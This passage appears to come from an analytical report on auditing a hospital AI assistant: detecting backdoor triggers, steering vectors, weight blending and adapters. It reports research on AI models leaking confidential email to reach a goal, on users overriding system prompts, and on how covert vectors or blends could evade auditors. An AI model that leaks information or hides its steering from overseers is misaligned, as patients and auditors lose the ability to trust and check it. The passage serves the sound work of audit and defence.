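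The hospital's auditor would struggle to get the labelled examples, because someone who has never seen the trigger has none, and Kaneko leaves open how to obtain them. The argument also doesn't cover attackers who write a trigger directly into the weights. A hospital that downloads a model from a public site usually can't tell which kind of attacker it should worry about.

### Finding triggers without knowing them

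Two methods from 2026 need no prior knowledge of the trigger. The first, a scanner built by Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft, works because backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that planted the backdoor. It has the model generate text under 510 sampling settings, collects fragments that keep recurring, and tests whether each one changes the model's behaviour as a trigger would, for example by making its answer much less random. According to Khilar's summary, the scanner detected 36 of 41 backdoored models and raised no false alarms.

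The detection method needs the model's files, so it doesn't work on a model that the hospital rents. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) also acknowledges that the method works best when the trigger produces one fixed response, and that it may miss other types of trigger. A trigger that tilted advice towards a certain painkiller would produce no fixed response, so the method might miss it.

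Triggers defined by meaning are even harder to find. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the memorisation idea, though not the complete scanner, on a model whose trigger was an obsessive interest in a fictional franchise. Only one of 512 texts sampled from the model was related to the trigger, and it would not have set off the backdoor. Qin, Hua and colleagues had an easier task because they knew the hidden behaviour and only had to find what caused it. Their methods worked on toy models but failed in more realistic settings.

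Khilar avoids running the suspect model at all. The method subtracts the weights of a trusted base model from those of the fine-tuned one, which leaves the change $\Delta W$ that fine-tuning made. It then measures how strongly that change acts on each token $k$ and compares the result with ordinary fine-tuned models:

$$z(k) = \frac{\lVert \Delta W\, x_k \rVert - \mu_k}{s_k}$$

Here $x_k$ is the token's representation where it enters a layer, and $\mu_k$ and $s_k$ are the mean and standard deviation of the same measurement across clean models. The comparison with clean models is essential because even two unrelated clean models agree closely on which tokens stand out (correlation 0.78). For a backdoor with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the method ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens. In the main test, it ranked a token from the trigger first for all 14 ordinary backdoors.

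Those models had fewer than 400 million weights and a simple task about capital cities. Khilar also built backdoors designed to evade the method, and some escaped it every time while remaining fully effective. Subtracting the base model would also make it hard to find a trigger planted before fine-tuning, like Gaperon's Latin phrase, because the trigger would be in both sets of weights and would largely cancel out. The hospital's own caution markers might also rank highly, so an auditor would have to set them aside before looking for anything suspicious.

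Auditors can therefore report that a named scanner found no trigger in a particular file, but they should not report that the declared markers are the only ones. An auditor at the server, at least, can readily check whether patients can produce a reserved marker, but it is hard for any auditor to check whether the list of markers is complete.

Stronger assurance would have to come from checking how the developer made the model. Goldwasser and colleagues discuss requiring the trainer to prove that it ran an agreed procedure, using random numbers it did not choose. Such a proof takes considerably more work than the training. It also suits a company that only supplies computing power, whereas a hospital usually buys a model because it lacks the developer's knowledge of how to train one.

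## How does a steering vector work, and does it hold up better against users than a prompt?

A user can write messages that contradict a system prompt and can sometimes imitate a conditioning token, because both reach the model as text. A steering vector acts directly on the model's activations, so no message can delete it. But the user's words also affect those activations, so a message can still work against the vector, and only experiments can show which has the stronger effect.

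### Making a vector from examples

The hospital could start with 200 questions about medicines, each paired with a cautious answer and an ordinary one. The model reads both versions of every pair while software records the activations at one layer. The next step is to average the differences, using a formula that Xie (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference*, gives in essentially this form:

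$$v = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\left(h_i^{+} - h_i^{-}\right)$$

Here $K$ is the number of pairs, and $h_i^{+}$ and $h_i^{-}$ are the activations for the cautious and ordinary versions of pair $i$. Anything the two versions share, such as the subject of ibuprofen, mostly cancels out. Once the model is in use, software adds the vector at the same layer:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

Suppose, for illustration, that a layer has only two activations (real layers have thousands). If they average (3, 1) for cautious answers and (1, 2) for ordinary ones, the steering vector is the difference, (2, −1). Adding it at a strength α of 0.5 changes activations of (1, 3) to (2, 2.5). A negative α shifts the activations in the opposite direction, so anyone who can change its sign can use the hospital's caution vector to make the assistant more reckless.

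Making a steering vector takes little time. In *Antidistillation is Cheap*, Ngo and Chattopadhyay (2026) built four vectors for different writing styles, each from 200 example pairs, in under five minutes in total. Engineers may not need example pairs at all. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap found that the fixed vector a single neuron adds to the activations can steer open-weight models about as well as a trained vector.

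But vectors made by simple averaging are often weak. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (Bao, Li et al., 2026) compares results on AxBench, a benchmark scored from 0 to 2 in which a model has to work a given concept into its answers. On two of Google's Gemma 2 models, mean-difference vectors scored about 0.3, while prompts scored 0.70 on the smaller model and 1.08 on the larger.

Wu and colleagues narrowed that gap with a training method called RePS, whose vectors scored 0.76 and 0.89. RePS adjusts the vector until adding it makes the model more likely to give an answer containing the concept than one without it, and removing that direction from the activations does the reverse. It used only 72 examples per concept.

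### Layer, strength and position

Engineers usually choose the layer by trial. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) tried the layers of an 80-layer Llama model one by one. A vector for honesty worked best around layer 26 and one for compassion at layer 29. Beyond layer 30, applying the compassion vector at a high fixed strength made the text much less coherent.

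They usually find the strength by trial too, generating answers at a dozen or so values of α and keeping the value whose answers a grading model scores highest. These values have no common scale across papers. Bao and colleagues list values from 2 to 50 for Gemma 2 and from 20 to several hundred for Qwen2.5-32B, a larger open model from Alibaba. Ngo and Chattopadhyay multiply α by the size of the activations it acts on, so their values lie between 0.03 and 0.1. Herbster and colleagues scale the vector so that a strength of 1 equals the average gap between the good and bad examples, which an auditor would find the easiest of these conventions to interpret.

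Steering also requires choosing which tokens to act on. Software can add the vector at every token or only at those the model generates. Bao and colleagues trained vectors that act on four tokens, the first two and last two of the input. The effect lasts because the model stores what it computes for those tokens and uses it throughout the reply. On Qwen2.5-32B, these vectors scored 1.10 on AxBench, slightly more than prompts (1.06) and more than vectors acting on every token (0.98).

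In the layers after it is added, a steering vector seems to work mainly by changing the information the model carries from one token to another. It has little effect on which tokens the model draws on. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) froze the part of the computation that selects those tokens and lost only about 9% of the steering effect.

A full declaration of the setting would therefore have to give the token positions as well as the vector, its layer and strength, and the exact model version.

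### When the vector is too strong

In the two-number example, a strength of 10 would turn (1, 3) into (21, −7), far from anything in the cautious examples. The later layers then receive activations unlike those in training, and the text gets worse. Xie shows a model repeating "Since" over and over under constant steering. One of Ngo and Chattopadhyay's vectors was meant to produce a short digression before a maths solution. When they didn't limit how many tokens it acted on, the model rambled and never reached an answer.

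Smaller errors are more worrying for a hospital because they look like normal answers. In another of Ngo and Chattopadhyay's examples, a steered model rounded a fraction partway through a sum and gave $9.96 instead of $10. A similar rounding error in a dose calculation might go unnoticed.

Bao and colleagues measured how much steering vectors can reduce a model's accuracy on maths word problems. Gemma-2-9B solved 93% of the problems without steering, but under 9% when a vector acted on every token to insert an unrelated concept. With the four-token vectors, it solved 67% to 68%. It still solved 89% when a prompt asked for the same concepts, so having to include an unrelated concept explains little of the loss. A caution vector might do less damage, since caution belongs in a medical answer, but the hospital would have to test this.

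Herbster and colleagues reduce the damage by steering only the tokens that seem to need it. Software measures how far each token's activations already point in the desired direction, $\rho = h \cdot \hat{v}$, where $\hat{v}$ is the vector scaled to length one. It then applies the rule

$$h' = \begin{cases} h + (s - \rho)\,\hat{v} & \text{if } \rho < m \\ h & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $m$ is a threshold and $s$ a target. A token that is already cautious enough passes through unchanged, and one below the threshold moves exactly to the target. Selective steering generally preserved the models' abilities better than a fixed strength did and caused less repetition in long conversations. It also makes the setting harder to describe, because the size of the push now depends on each token. An auditor who knew the rule would still have to rerun the model to learn how much the vector had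 changed a given answer.

### When users try to override the rule

Wu and colleagues ran the most direct comparison of prompts and vectors. They first tested how well each kept a concept out of a model's answers when users' requests invited the concept but didn't tell the model to disregard its instructions. They then tested 20 rules similar to those in system prompts, with users explicitly trying to override them. The scores below are for two Gemma 3 models, with 12 and 27 billion weights. They use the 0-to-2 rating introduced earlier, in which a useless answer gets no credit for following the rule.

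| Test | Model | Prompt before the user's message | Prompt after it | Steering vector (RePS) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No override attempt | 12B | 1.297 | not tested | 1.035 |
| No override attempt | 27B | 1.258 | not tested | 1.031 |
| Override attempt | 12B | 0.427 | 0.171 | 0.870 |
| Override attempt | 27B | 0.275 | 0.135 | 0.734 |

Prompts scored higher than vectors until users tried to override the steering, at which point vectors scored at least twice as high. Prompts also scored lower on the larger model, falling from 0.561 on Gemma-2-9B to 0.275 on the 27B model. Wu and colleagues explain that a model that is better at following instructions is also better at following an instruction to ignore earlier ones. A vector's effect doesn't depend on which of two conflicting texts the model follows.

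A steering vector's advantage over a prompt depends on the layer where it is applied. On Gemma-2-9B, a vector at layer 20 scored 0.952, well above the prompt, but one at layer 31 scored 0.518, slightly below it. A hospital that chose the wrong layer could end up with a vector that is easier for users to override than the prompt it replaced.

In another test on the 12B model, the input contained a long series of example exchanges that broke the rule. The vector again did much better than a prompt placed before the user's message. A prompt placed after the user's message did about as well as the vector, but its text tended to leak into the answers, and this placement had scored worst against direct override attempts. Only the vector did reasonably well in both tests.

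These scores may not apply directly to the hospital. The test used only twenty rules, and simple programs could check whether the model had kept each one, whereas "Be careful about doses" calls for judgement. The two halves of the table also use different concepts, so the fall from 1.035 to 0.870 doesn't measure how much the override attempts weakened the vector's effect.

The prompts may also have been at a disadvantage. Wu and colleagues placed the prompt text before or after the user's message, and Bao and colleagues note that Gemma 2 has no separate system role. The newest closed models have one. In the audit by Serpa and colleagues, several of these closed models never revealed their secret, while every Gemma model tested did. The vector's advantage may therefore be largest on open-weight models.

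### Tests since then

The closest replication so far is by Bao and colleagues, who reversed the test by using vectors to add a concept and user messages to ask the model to leave it out. Across 50 concepts, prompts were again the easiest to override. Vectors acting on every token at full strength were the hardest to override, but that kind also ruined the models' arithmetic. Cutting their strength to 80% or 50% did not remove this trade-off, though the four-token vectors balanced the two better. The models were Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5-32B, both from 2024.

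Ngo and Chattopadhyay give one example, on Gemma-3-12B, in which an instruction to use plain language completely cancelled a prompt that asked for technical jargon but had no visible effect on a steering vector for jargon. They report no scores for this. The steered answer also strayed from the maths problem it was supposed to solve, so it might have lost a lot of marks on a measure that counts usefulness, such as Wu and colleagues'.

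On the open models tested so far, steering vectors look moderately hard for users to bypass, and harder than prompts, but the evidence is thin. No published test seems to have repeated the comparison on a model newer than Gemma 3, which came out in March 2025.

When no user is trying to defeat it, a vector may add little. Sampedro Mazon, Yoon and Saad (2026), in *What Roles Do System Prompts Really Assign?*, gave two open models occupational roles, such as a corporate lawyer, through a prompt, a vector or both. On Qwen2.5-7B the vector alone at best matched the prompt, and on Llama-3.1-8B it fell about 20 percentage points short. Using both worked best, raising the share of successful answers 5 to 8 points above the prompt alone wherever the text stayed coherent. Over 30 turns of conversation on Qwen, however, the role faded about as fast with the vector as with the prompt, even though software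 applied the vector at every turn. The hospital would probably do best to keep its written policy, add a mild vector and check how the assistant behaves late in a long conversation.

### Correcting a malicious system prompt

A vector can also counteract the system prompt. Herbster and colleagues gave Llama-3.3-70B and the newer Qwen3.6-27B system prompts that told them to hide a mistake from the user, or to be dismissive towards someone in distress. They then steered the models towards honesty or compassion. On Llama, steering at the best layers produced honesty scores of about 62 to 77 out of 100 and compassion scores of 71 to 78. They describe these results as close to the models' behaviour under a good prompt.

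The same honesty vector worked outside the situations used to build it. On MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to lie, it raised Llama's honesty score from 53.6% to between 75% and 81%, depending on the steering rule. It also corrected a copy of Llama that had become less honest after fine-tuning on risky financial advice, even though the vector came from the original model. A hospital that updates its model by light fine-tuning may therefore be able to keep its old vector, but one result about honesty is weak evidence that a vector for caution would also keep working.

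A vector that can cancel a bad system prompt can presumably cancel a good one too. The hospital could publish its cautious policy and send it to the model with every question, while an administrator used a vector to steer the model towards giving doses freely. An auditor who checked only the input logs would find no sign of the steering.

### Does a vector do what its label says?

A file called "caution" might also make the assistant more deferential or less willing to explain a risk. Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026) tested for such side effects in *Steering Geometry*, using the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of human values, which arranges values in a circle. Neighbouring values, such as benevolence and universalism, support each other, while opposite values, such as self-direction and conformity, conflict.

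With 20 values spaced 18 degrees apart, the theory predicts how similar any two vectors should be:

$$T = \cos(18^\circ \times k)$$

where $k$ is the number of steps between the two values around the circle. Neighbours should score 0.95 and opposites −1. Abootorabi and colleagues built a vector for each value and compared the real similarities with the predicted ones. A rank correlation of 1 would mean a perfect match, and 0 no relation.

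| How the vector is made or applied | Qwen3.5-9B before instruction tuning | After instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|
| CAA (mean difference, added) | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| SphericalSteer (rotates the activations, keeping their size) | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| ODESteer (moves them in many small steps) | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| BiPO (trained directly on the desired answers) | 0.12 | −0.01 |

The vectors from the first three methods modestly reflected the structure of human values, while those from BiPO and two similar methods had no statistically reliable relation to it. All the methods were about equally good at promoting the value they targeted, so testing that value alone would not have distinguished them. But when vectors from the first three methods promoted a value, they also tended to raise neighbouring values and lower opposing ones, while the trained vectors from BiPO and the two similar methods affected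 other values less predictably.

The hospital would almost certainly use an instruction-tuned model, and even the best of these correlations is low for such models. Its choice of steering method may also be awkward, because RePS, which produced the vectors that resisted users in Wu and colleagues' test, builds on BiPO. Abootorabi and colleagues did not test RePS, so its side effects could be better or worse than BiPO's. They also measured behaviour by having models choose between two written answers, which may not predict what a model writes to a patient.

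The label can fail in other ways. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reports that seven kinds of training prompt for the same behaviour produced seven vectors pointing in different directions. All of them worked on average, but the size of the effect varied widely. Better training examples did not fix this, and some behaviours were harder to steer. Even a consistent vector may have little effect. Sampedro Mazon and colleagues repeatedly extracted almost the same role vectors from Llama, but adding them barely changed what the model wrote.

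The most worrying result for an auditor is that Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single vector that steers a model towards four different tasks at four different strengths. Hewitt also trained two vectors that each steered well for one task but, when added together, steered for an unrelated third. These vectors were made deliberately, so they don't show that ordinary vectors behave this way. But an auditor who approves a vector at strength α = 4 can't assume it is safe at α = 8, or that two approved vectors are safe together. Someone who wanted to deceive an auditor could supply a vector that makes the model cautious at the declared strength but has a different effect at another.

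### Harmless-looking vectors can weaken refusals

A steering vector can also weaken safeguards unrelated to its purpose. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (2026) measured how well models resisted attempts to extract harmful content before and after steering. Resistance fell on every model tested, by 35% to 55% on an eight-billion-weight Llama model. The methods that steered most effectively tended to reduce resistance most. Fluency and scores on standard tests of knowledge and maths stayed largely the same, so a hospital that checked only the quality of the answers would have missed the drop in resistance.

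*Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) found that mean-difference vectors reliably changed how often such attacks succeeded, with larger effects in larger models. The vectors also made models refuse harmless requests more often. A caution vector could therefore make the assistant refuse reasonable questions and also make it easier to misuse.

Engineers can repair at least some of this damage. In *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026), vectors for three behaviours, including corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), made attacks more successful on two Qwen2.5 models and one Llama model. Repaired versions of the vectors brought attack success rates back to the unsteered level or below. The hospital should ask its supplier for similar results for the exact vector and strength it plans to use.

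A vector may protect its own rule against override attempts better than a prompt does and still leave the model as a whole easier to bypass.

### Who knows that a vector is in use

Steering scores well on reversibility. Setting the strength α to zero stops the steering from the next token onward, although, as with a prompt, earlier replies can still influence later ones. Steering scores much worse on transparency. Patients can't see the vector, and hospital staff see a file of several thousand numbers whose meaning they can learn only by testing. An employee could replace the file and leave its name and strength unchanged. Verifiability is moderate if the hospital runs the model, because an auditor with access to the server can compare the file in use with an approved copy, and one with access to the model's activations can look for traces of steering. If the hospital rents the model, it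 has to rely on what the developer says.

The best-known public use of steering was Golden Gate Claude, a demonstration that Anthropic opened to the public for a day in May 2024. Engineers had turned up the model's internal feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, and it brought the bridge into answers on almost any subject. As of December 2026, no company appears to have said publicly that it uses a steering vector in a general-purpose assistant.

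That silence is weak evidence that nobody uses steering vectors. Speed is not an obstacle, because a vector adds so little computation. Companies have better reasons to hold back, since vectors can damage the model's abilities and each one takes work to tune.

Ngo and Chattopadhyay also propose that companies secretly steer the answers given to users they suspect of copying a model by training another on its answers. A secret key would select one of four styles for each of these users' requests, and everyone else would get normal answers. They tested the steering but not the detection of suspects, and nothing suggests that a company has adopted the scheme. It would create a problem for auditors, because one proposed sign of copying is an unusually large number of questions in a short time. An auditor testing the hospital's assistant would also send many questions quickly, and might end up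 testing a setting that no patient receives.

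## How does blending fine-tuned weights set a model's behaviour, and can the blend be measured?

Unlike a steering vector, weight interpolation makes the hospital's model more cautious by changing its weights. Because weights are numbers stored in a file, an auditor who has the blended weights and the weights they were made from can calculate the proportions of the blend.

If $\theta_0$ stands for the ordinary weights and $\theta_1$ for those of the very cautious version, the blend is

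$$\theta(\lambda) = \theta_0 + \lambda(\theta_1 - \theta_0)$$

At λ = 0.6, every weight has moved 60% of the way from its ordinary value to its cautious one. A weight of 0.50 in the ordinary version and 0.60 in the cautious version becomes 0.56. The server then runs a single model of the usual size, so each answer takes no more compute than before.

### Why points between two fine-tunes usually work

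A model's output is not a linear function of its weights, so averaging two models' weights could easily produce nonsense. Models trained separately from scratch generally can't be blended this way, because they may do the same job with their internal parts in a different order, and averaging would then mix unrelated parts.

Fine-tuning avoids the problem because both versions start from the same weights and stay close to them. *System 1&2 Synergy via Dynamic Model Interpolation* (Yang, Si and colleagues, 2026) compared a version of a model that answers directly with one that reasons at length first. The cosine similarity of their weights was above 0.99 in every layer, where 1 means that the weights point in exactly the same direction. When the weights are this close, blending them has nearly the same effect as averaging the two models' predictions.

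Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, give a precise condition for a blend to work. If $R$ is a score for some quality, such as caution, then

$$R(\theta(\lambda)) \ge (1-\lambda)\,R(\theta_0) + \lambda\,R(\theta_1)$$

If the ordinary version scores 40 for caution and the cautious one 80, the halfway blend should score at least 60. Rame and colleagues treat this as a working hypothesis. It held in their experiments on text, images and simulated movement, but they proved an approximate version only for a simplified case.

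Blending can fail to produce intermediate behaviour. *AlphaWiSE* (2026) describes two versions of a multimodal model whose intermediate blends performed poorly. Choosing the best single coefficient barely helped, while using a separate coefficient for each block of weights helped much more. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) scaled down the fine-tuning of reward models, which score other models' answers. Three-quarters strength brought some improvement in one setting, but smaller coefficients made performance substantially worse. The hospital therefore can't assume that λ = 0.3 gives a milder version of λ = 1.

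### From task arithmetic to a runtime setting

In *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022), Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues called the difference $\tau = \theta_1 - \theta_0$ a task vector and showed that engineers could add it to a model, subtract it or combine it with others. To make GPT-2 Large less toxic, the team first fine-tuned a copy on toxic online comments, which raised the share of toxic outputs from 4.8% to 57%. They then subtracted that change in weights from the original model, which cut its share to 0.8% with almost no loss of fluency. Fine-tuning on non-toxic comments only cut the share to 1.8%.

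As with a steering vector, a negative setting would probably make the assistant less cautious than the ordinary version. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that combined vectors can interact to produce behaviour that a simple linear model doesn't predict. So if the hospital added a vector for plain language to the one for caution, it would have to test the combination.

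Rame and colleagues applied the same arithmetic to competing goals. They fine-tuned one copy of LLaMA-7B to write complete summaries and another to write factual ones, then chose λ after training. Varying λ from 0 to 1 gave much the same range of trade-offs as training a new model for every mixture. The conditioning methods in MAESTRO and *One Model for All* offer similar choices, but they put the requested mixture in the input, where a patient might type a competing one. A blend sets the mixture in the weights instead.

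Blending is now fast enough to repeat for every question. Yang and colleagues' system estimates how much reasoning a question needs and sets λ accordingly. Merging the weights takes about five seconds if the server has to load both versions first, and under a second if they are already in memory. A hospital using such a system could declare its rule for choosing λ but not a single value, because two patients could get answers from different blends a minute apart.

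### Constitutional adapters

Companies often store a fine-tuned change as an adapter instead of a second full model. The commonest kind, called LoRA, represents the change to a large matrix of weights $W$ as the product of two much thinner matrices, $B$ and $A$. The server runs

$$W' = W + s\,BA$$

where $s$ is the strength. This is weight interpolation under another name, since $s = 0$ gives the original model, $s = 1$ the fully adapted one, and values in between a blend.

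*Constitutional Adapters* (Lowet and Kurzeja, 2026) uses adapters to make small open models follow a written statement of values. Claude Opus 5 wrote about 18,000 documents based on the constitution that Anthropic publishes for its Claude models. Some were conversations in which an assistant gives advice on a difficult situation, and others were stories about an AI character with the right principles. None contained a harmful request. A nearly identical process produced a control set based on a handbook about careful work, which contains nothing about values.

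Lowet and Kurzeja trained one adapter on each set and subtracted the control adapter:

$$\Delta W = B_C A_C - B_K A_K$$

Here $C$ stands for the constitution and $K$ for the control. Both adapters learn the tone and format of the synthetic documents, and subtraction removes much of what they share. For Qwen3.5-4B, which has about four billion weights, the difference contains only about 426,000 numbers. The server then runs $W + \alpha\,\Delta W$.

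The adapter's advantage over system prompts and refusal steering was largest in two tests where another AI model tried to elicit harmful content over several turns, adjusting its requests after each reply. The table shows how often the attacker succeeded against Qwen3.5-4B.

| Protection | Test A | Test B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 95% |
| System prompt about safety | 96% | 90% |
| Steering vector for refusal | 91% | 88% |
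| Constitutional adapter (three training runs) | 65% to 83% | 47% to 67% |

Without the subtraction, the adapter gave about half as much protection. A steering method trained on the same two sets of documents did about as well overall, so the advantage seems to come more from the documents and the subtraction than from changing weights instead of activations.

System prompts did much better against single-message attacks, until Lowet and Kurzeja inserted long, unrelated text between the prompt and the attack. With enough of this text, the prompted model resisted less often than a model with no prompt, while the adapter kept working. A patient who pastes in years of medical records could separate the hospital's policy from later messages by a similar amount of text.

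The adapter also affected behaviour unrelated to users' requests. In a simulation where the model handled a company's email and could leak embarrassing information to reach its goal, it leaked the information in 39% of runs without protection and in 6% or fewer with the adapter.

Along with these gains, the refusal rate on harmless questions that sound dangerous rose from 5% to between 12% and 40%, depending on the training run. Success on programming tasks fell from 46% to about 25%. Lowet and Kurzeja call these side effects moderate, which seems to understate the drop in programming. The hospital could accept an assistant that writes bad code, but not one that refuses 40% of these harmless questions.

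The three training runs used the same documents, method and strength (α = 1), and differed only in their random starting point. The run that resisted the attacker best also refused harmless questions most often. A declaration of "constitutional adapter, α = 1" would therefore cover assistants that behave quite differently, so an auditor would need the exact adapter file. The models had at most eight billion weights, and on the three other model families the effects were generally smaller and more variable.

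Lowet and Kurzeja tried strengths from 0.5 to 1.25 and found a smooth trade-off between resisting attacks and answering harmless questions. They suggest that a company could raise α during a session that looks abusive instead of ending it. An auditor's tests might trigger the increase, as with the secret steering that Ngo and Chattopadhyay propose.

### Behaviour does not follow λ evenly

A smooth trade-off can still be steep in places. In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) trained adapters that let models report when someone has added a steering vector to their activations. They then ran Gemma 2 9B with its adapter at five strengths. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge, and GSM8K is a set of school maths problems.

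| Adapter strength | Steering detected | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 73.9% | 82.8% |
| 0.5 | 43% | 70.9% | 78.1% |
| 0.7 | 77% | 67.0% | 66.5% |
| 0.9 | 100% | 58.0% | 33.2% |
| 1.0 | 95% | 51.1% | 13.0% |

Raising the adapter's strength from 0 to 0.5 produced almost half the trained behaviour and lowered the model's MMLU score by three points. Going from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the score by another 13 points and removed more than half of the model's remaining maths ability. Going from 0.9 to 1 made the model worse at everything, including the task it had been trained for. If a caution adapter behaved like this one, a hospital that raised the strength from 0.7 to 0.9 as a precaution could end up with an assistant that gets dose calculations wrong.

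Other behaviours appear within a narrow range of λ. When Yang and colleagues blended the two versions of Qwen3-4B, the share of answers with visible reasoning was 0% at λ = 0.3, 64% at 0.5 and 100% at 0.7. Accuracy rose much more evenly, from 81% to 85% and then 90%. With a different pair of models, λ = 0.5 produced visible reasoning in only 18% of answers, so λ, like a steering strength, means little unless the files it applies to are also known.

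Engineers can also choose values below 0 or above 1. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) tried this with programming models and found that the trade-off between correct and efficient code continued for some distance beyond both ends of that range. Further out, performance got worse, and this happened sooner for a model with 7 billion weights than for one with 32 billion.

One reason caution brings side effects may be that it has no separate place in the weights. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, looked for such a place in five Llama and Qwen models. They found the strongest directions in the change that safety training had made to each model's weights. Then they fine-tuned the models further, on maths problems or on harmful answers, and kept only the part of each update that lay along those directions. The directions amplified both kinds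 of learning. When the training data mixed maths with harmful answers, removing the same directions from the update reduced both the harm and the maths ability.

This result seems to conflict with Lowet and Kurzeja's view that following a constitution is a simple, linear property of a model, but both results can be right. An adapter can add caution even if nobody can isolate the caution already in a model, and the lost programming ability suggests that their adapter did not isolate it either.

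### Calculating λ from the weights

Suppose the auditor has the ordinary weights $\theta_0$, the cautious weights $\theta_1$ and the weights $\theta$ that the hospital's server is using. Let $\Delta = \theta_1 - \theta_0$. The blend that fits best has

$$\lambda = \frac{\langle \theta - \theta_0,\ \Delta \rangle}{\lVert \Delta \rVert^2}$$

The top of the fraction multiplies matching entries of the two lists and adds up the results, and the bottom is the sum of the squares of $\Delta$. Whatever the blend does not explain is the remainder:

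$$r = \theta - \theta_0 - \lambda\Delta$$

A model with two weights might have $\theta_0 = (1, 2)$ and $\theta_1 = (3, 6)$, so $\Delta = (2, 4)$ and $\lVert \Delta \rVert^2 = 20$. If the server is using weights (2.2, 4.4), they differ from $\theta_0$ by (1.2, 2.4), and λ = (2.4 + 9.6)/20 = 0.6. The remainder is zero, so the weights are exactly what a hospital declaring λ = 0.6 should have.

If the server is using (2.2, 4.9), the formula gives λ = (2.4 + 11.6)/20 = 0.7, but a true blend at 0.7 would be (2.4, 4.8). The remainder, (−0.2, 0.1), shows that someone changed something other than λ. It also makes the 0.7 misleading, because the hospital may have used 0.6 and then altered one weight, with part of that change raising the calculated λ. In a model with billions of weights, an unrelated change would usually barely affect the calculated λ, but it would still leave a remainder.

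A remainder can have an innocent cause, such as rounding the weights to save memory. The auditor can check for this by building the declared blend, rounding it the same way and comparing the two files. A remainder of zero rules out undeclared changes only to the weights, since the hospital could still be using an undeclared prompt or steering vector.

*modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) does this calculation on real models. Hobbyists publish many blends, and the results are easy to check when the recipe is published too. For a model with seven billion weights, the program reads 100 to 300 megabytes of samples instead of the full 15 gigabytes. For a blend of three models with published shares of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, it recovered 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291.

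Another published blend used a different λ in each layer, and the program's estimates for the attention layers followed the recipe almost perfectly (correlation 0.999). Auditors need this level of detail because an average doesn't show how the blend varies between layers. *GRIP* (2026) learns 74 separate coefficients for Qwen3-4B, which all start at 0.8 but typically differ from layer to layer by about 0.3 after training. A supplier could truthfully declare an average λ of 0.6 for a model with very little of the cautious version in some layers.

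The calculation depends on having the right starting models. When Bin Adil and Aamir left out a model's true parent, the program assigned 44% to a grandparent, though it did not classify the result as a blend. The hospital's auditor would therefore need the supplier to hand over the cautious version as well as the blend. The program also can't reliably distinguish weights rounded to four bits from a light fine-tune, and someone who disguises the weights can defeat most of its comparisons.

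The server may leave the model's file unchanged and apply an adapter only in memory. An auditor who examined only the file would then calculate λ = 0 even while patients were getting answers generated at λ = 0.6. The auditor has to inspect either the adapter and its strength on the running server or the combined weights in the server's memory.

### Who can change the blend

A patient's message can't change a fixed λ, but it may affect the setting in a system like Yang and colleagues', which chooses λ from the question. A patient can also get around the blend without changing it. Even with the constitutional adapter, the automated attacker succeeded in roughly half to four-fifths of its attempts. A blend probably deserves a middling score for resisting users, though nobody seems to have tested one against patients trying to get a dose out of a cautious assistant.

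Anyone who holds the weights can set λ to any value. At the hospital, an administrator could lower an adapter's strength by editing one number, and could restore it just as quickly. If the server runs a merged file, the administrator would have to load a saved copy of the previous file to undo the change. Someone with a private copy of an open-weight blend can ignore the blend and run the original model.

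Patients can't see λ, and hospital staff can see it but need tests to learn how it affects the model's behaviour. The blend is moderately verifiable, because the calculation is exact but requires access to the weights. If the hospital rents its model, the developer holds all three sets of weights, so the hospital's auditor can't do the calculation.

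## How does guidance during decoding work, and who can switch it off?

If the hospital blends weights, its extra caution is part of the model, and an auditor with the weights can calculate how much was added. Decoding-time guidance leaves the weights unchanged. The model computes its logits as usual, and separate code on the server adjusts them before sampling each token.

Suppose a patient asks whether ibuprofen is safe with a blood thinner, and the reply can begin only with "Yes", "Perhaps" or "No". The model's logits for these words are (2, 1, 0). To make the assistant more cautious, the code adds (−1, 1, 0) to them, either once or twice.

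| Guidance | Logits | "Yes" | "Perhaps" | "No" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 1, 0) | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Added once | (1, 2, 0) | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0.09 |
| Added twice | (0, 3, 0) | 0.05 | 0.91 | 0.05 |

Adding the numbers once makes "Perhaps" the most likely opening. Adding them twice also halves the probability of "No", even though its logit stays the same, because the three probabilities must sum to 1.

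The code can get these numbers by comparing the logits of two models or two prompts, or by using a reward model to score possible continuations of the answer.

### Comparing two sets of logits

Methods that compare logits mostly follow the pattern

$$z' = z + \alpha\,(z^{+} - z^{-})$$

where $z$ is the logits of the model in use, $z^{+}$ comes from a model or prompt with the desired behaviour, $z^{-}$ comes from one without it, and α is the strength. As with a steering vector, whatever the two have in common mostly cancels out.

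DExperts (2021) took $z^{+}$ from an "expert" model trained on desirable text and $z^{-}$ from an "anti-expert" trained on undesirable text. Proxy-tuning (2024) used the difference between a small model before and after fine-tuning to steer a much larger, untuned model. Decoding-time realignment (2024) mixed the logits of a model before and after safety training, so a company could choose the strength of that training afterwards.

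*Steer Model beyond Assistant* needs only one model. The server runs it twice for every token, once with the company's system prompt and once with a default such as "You are a helpful assistant", and amplifies the difference:

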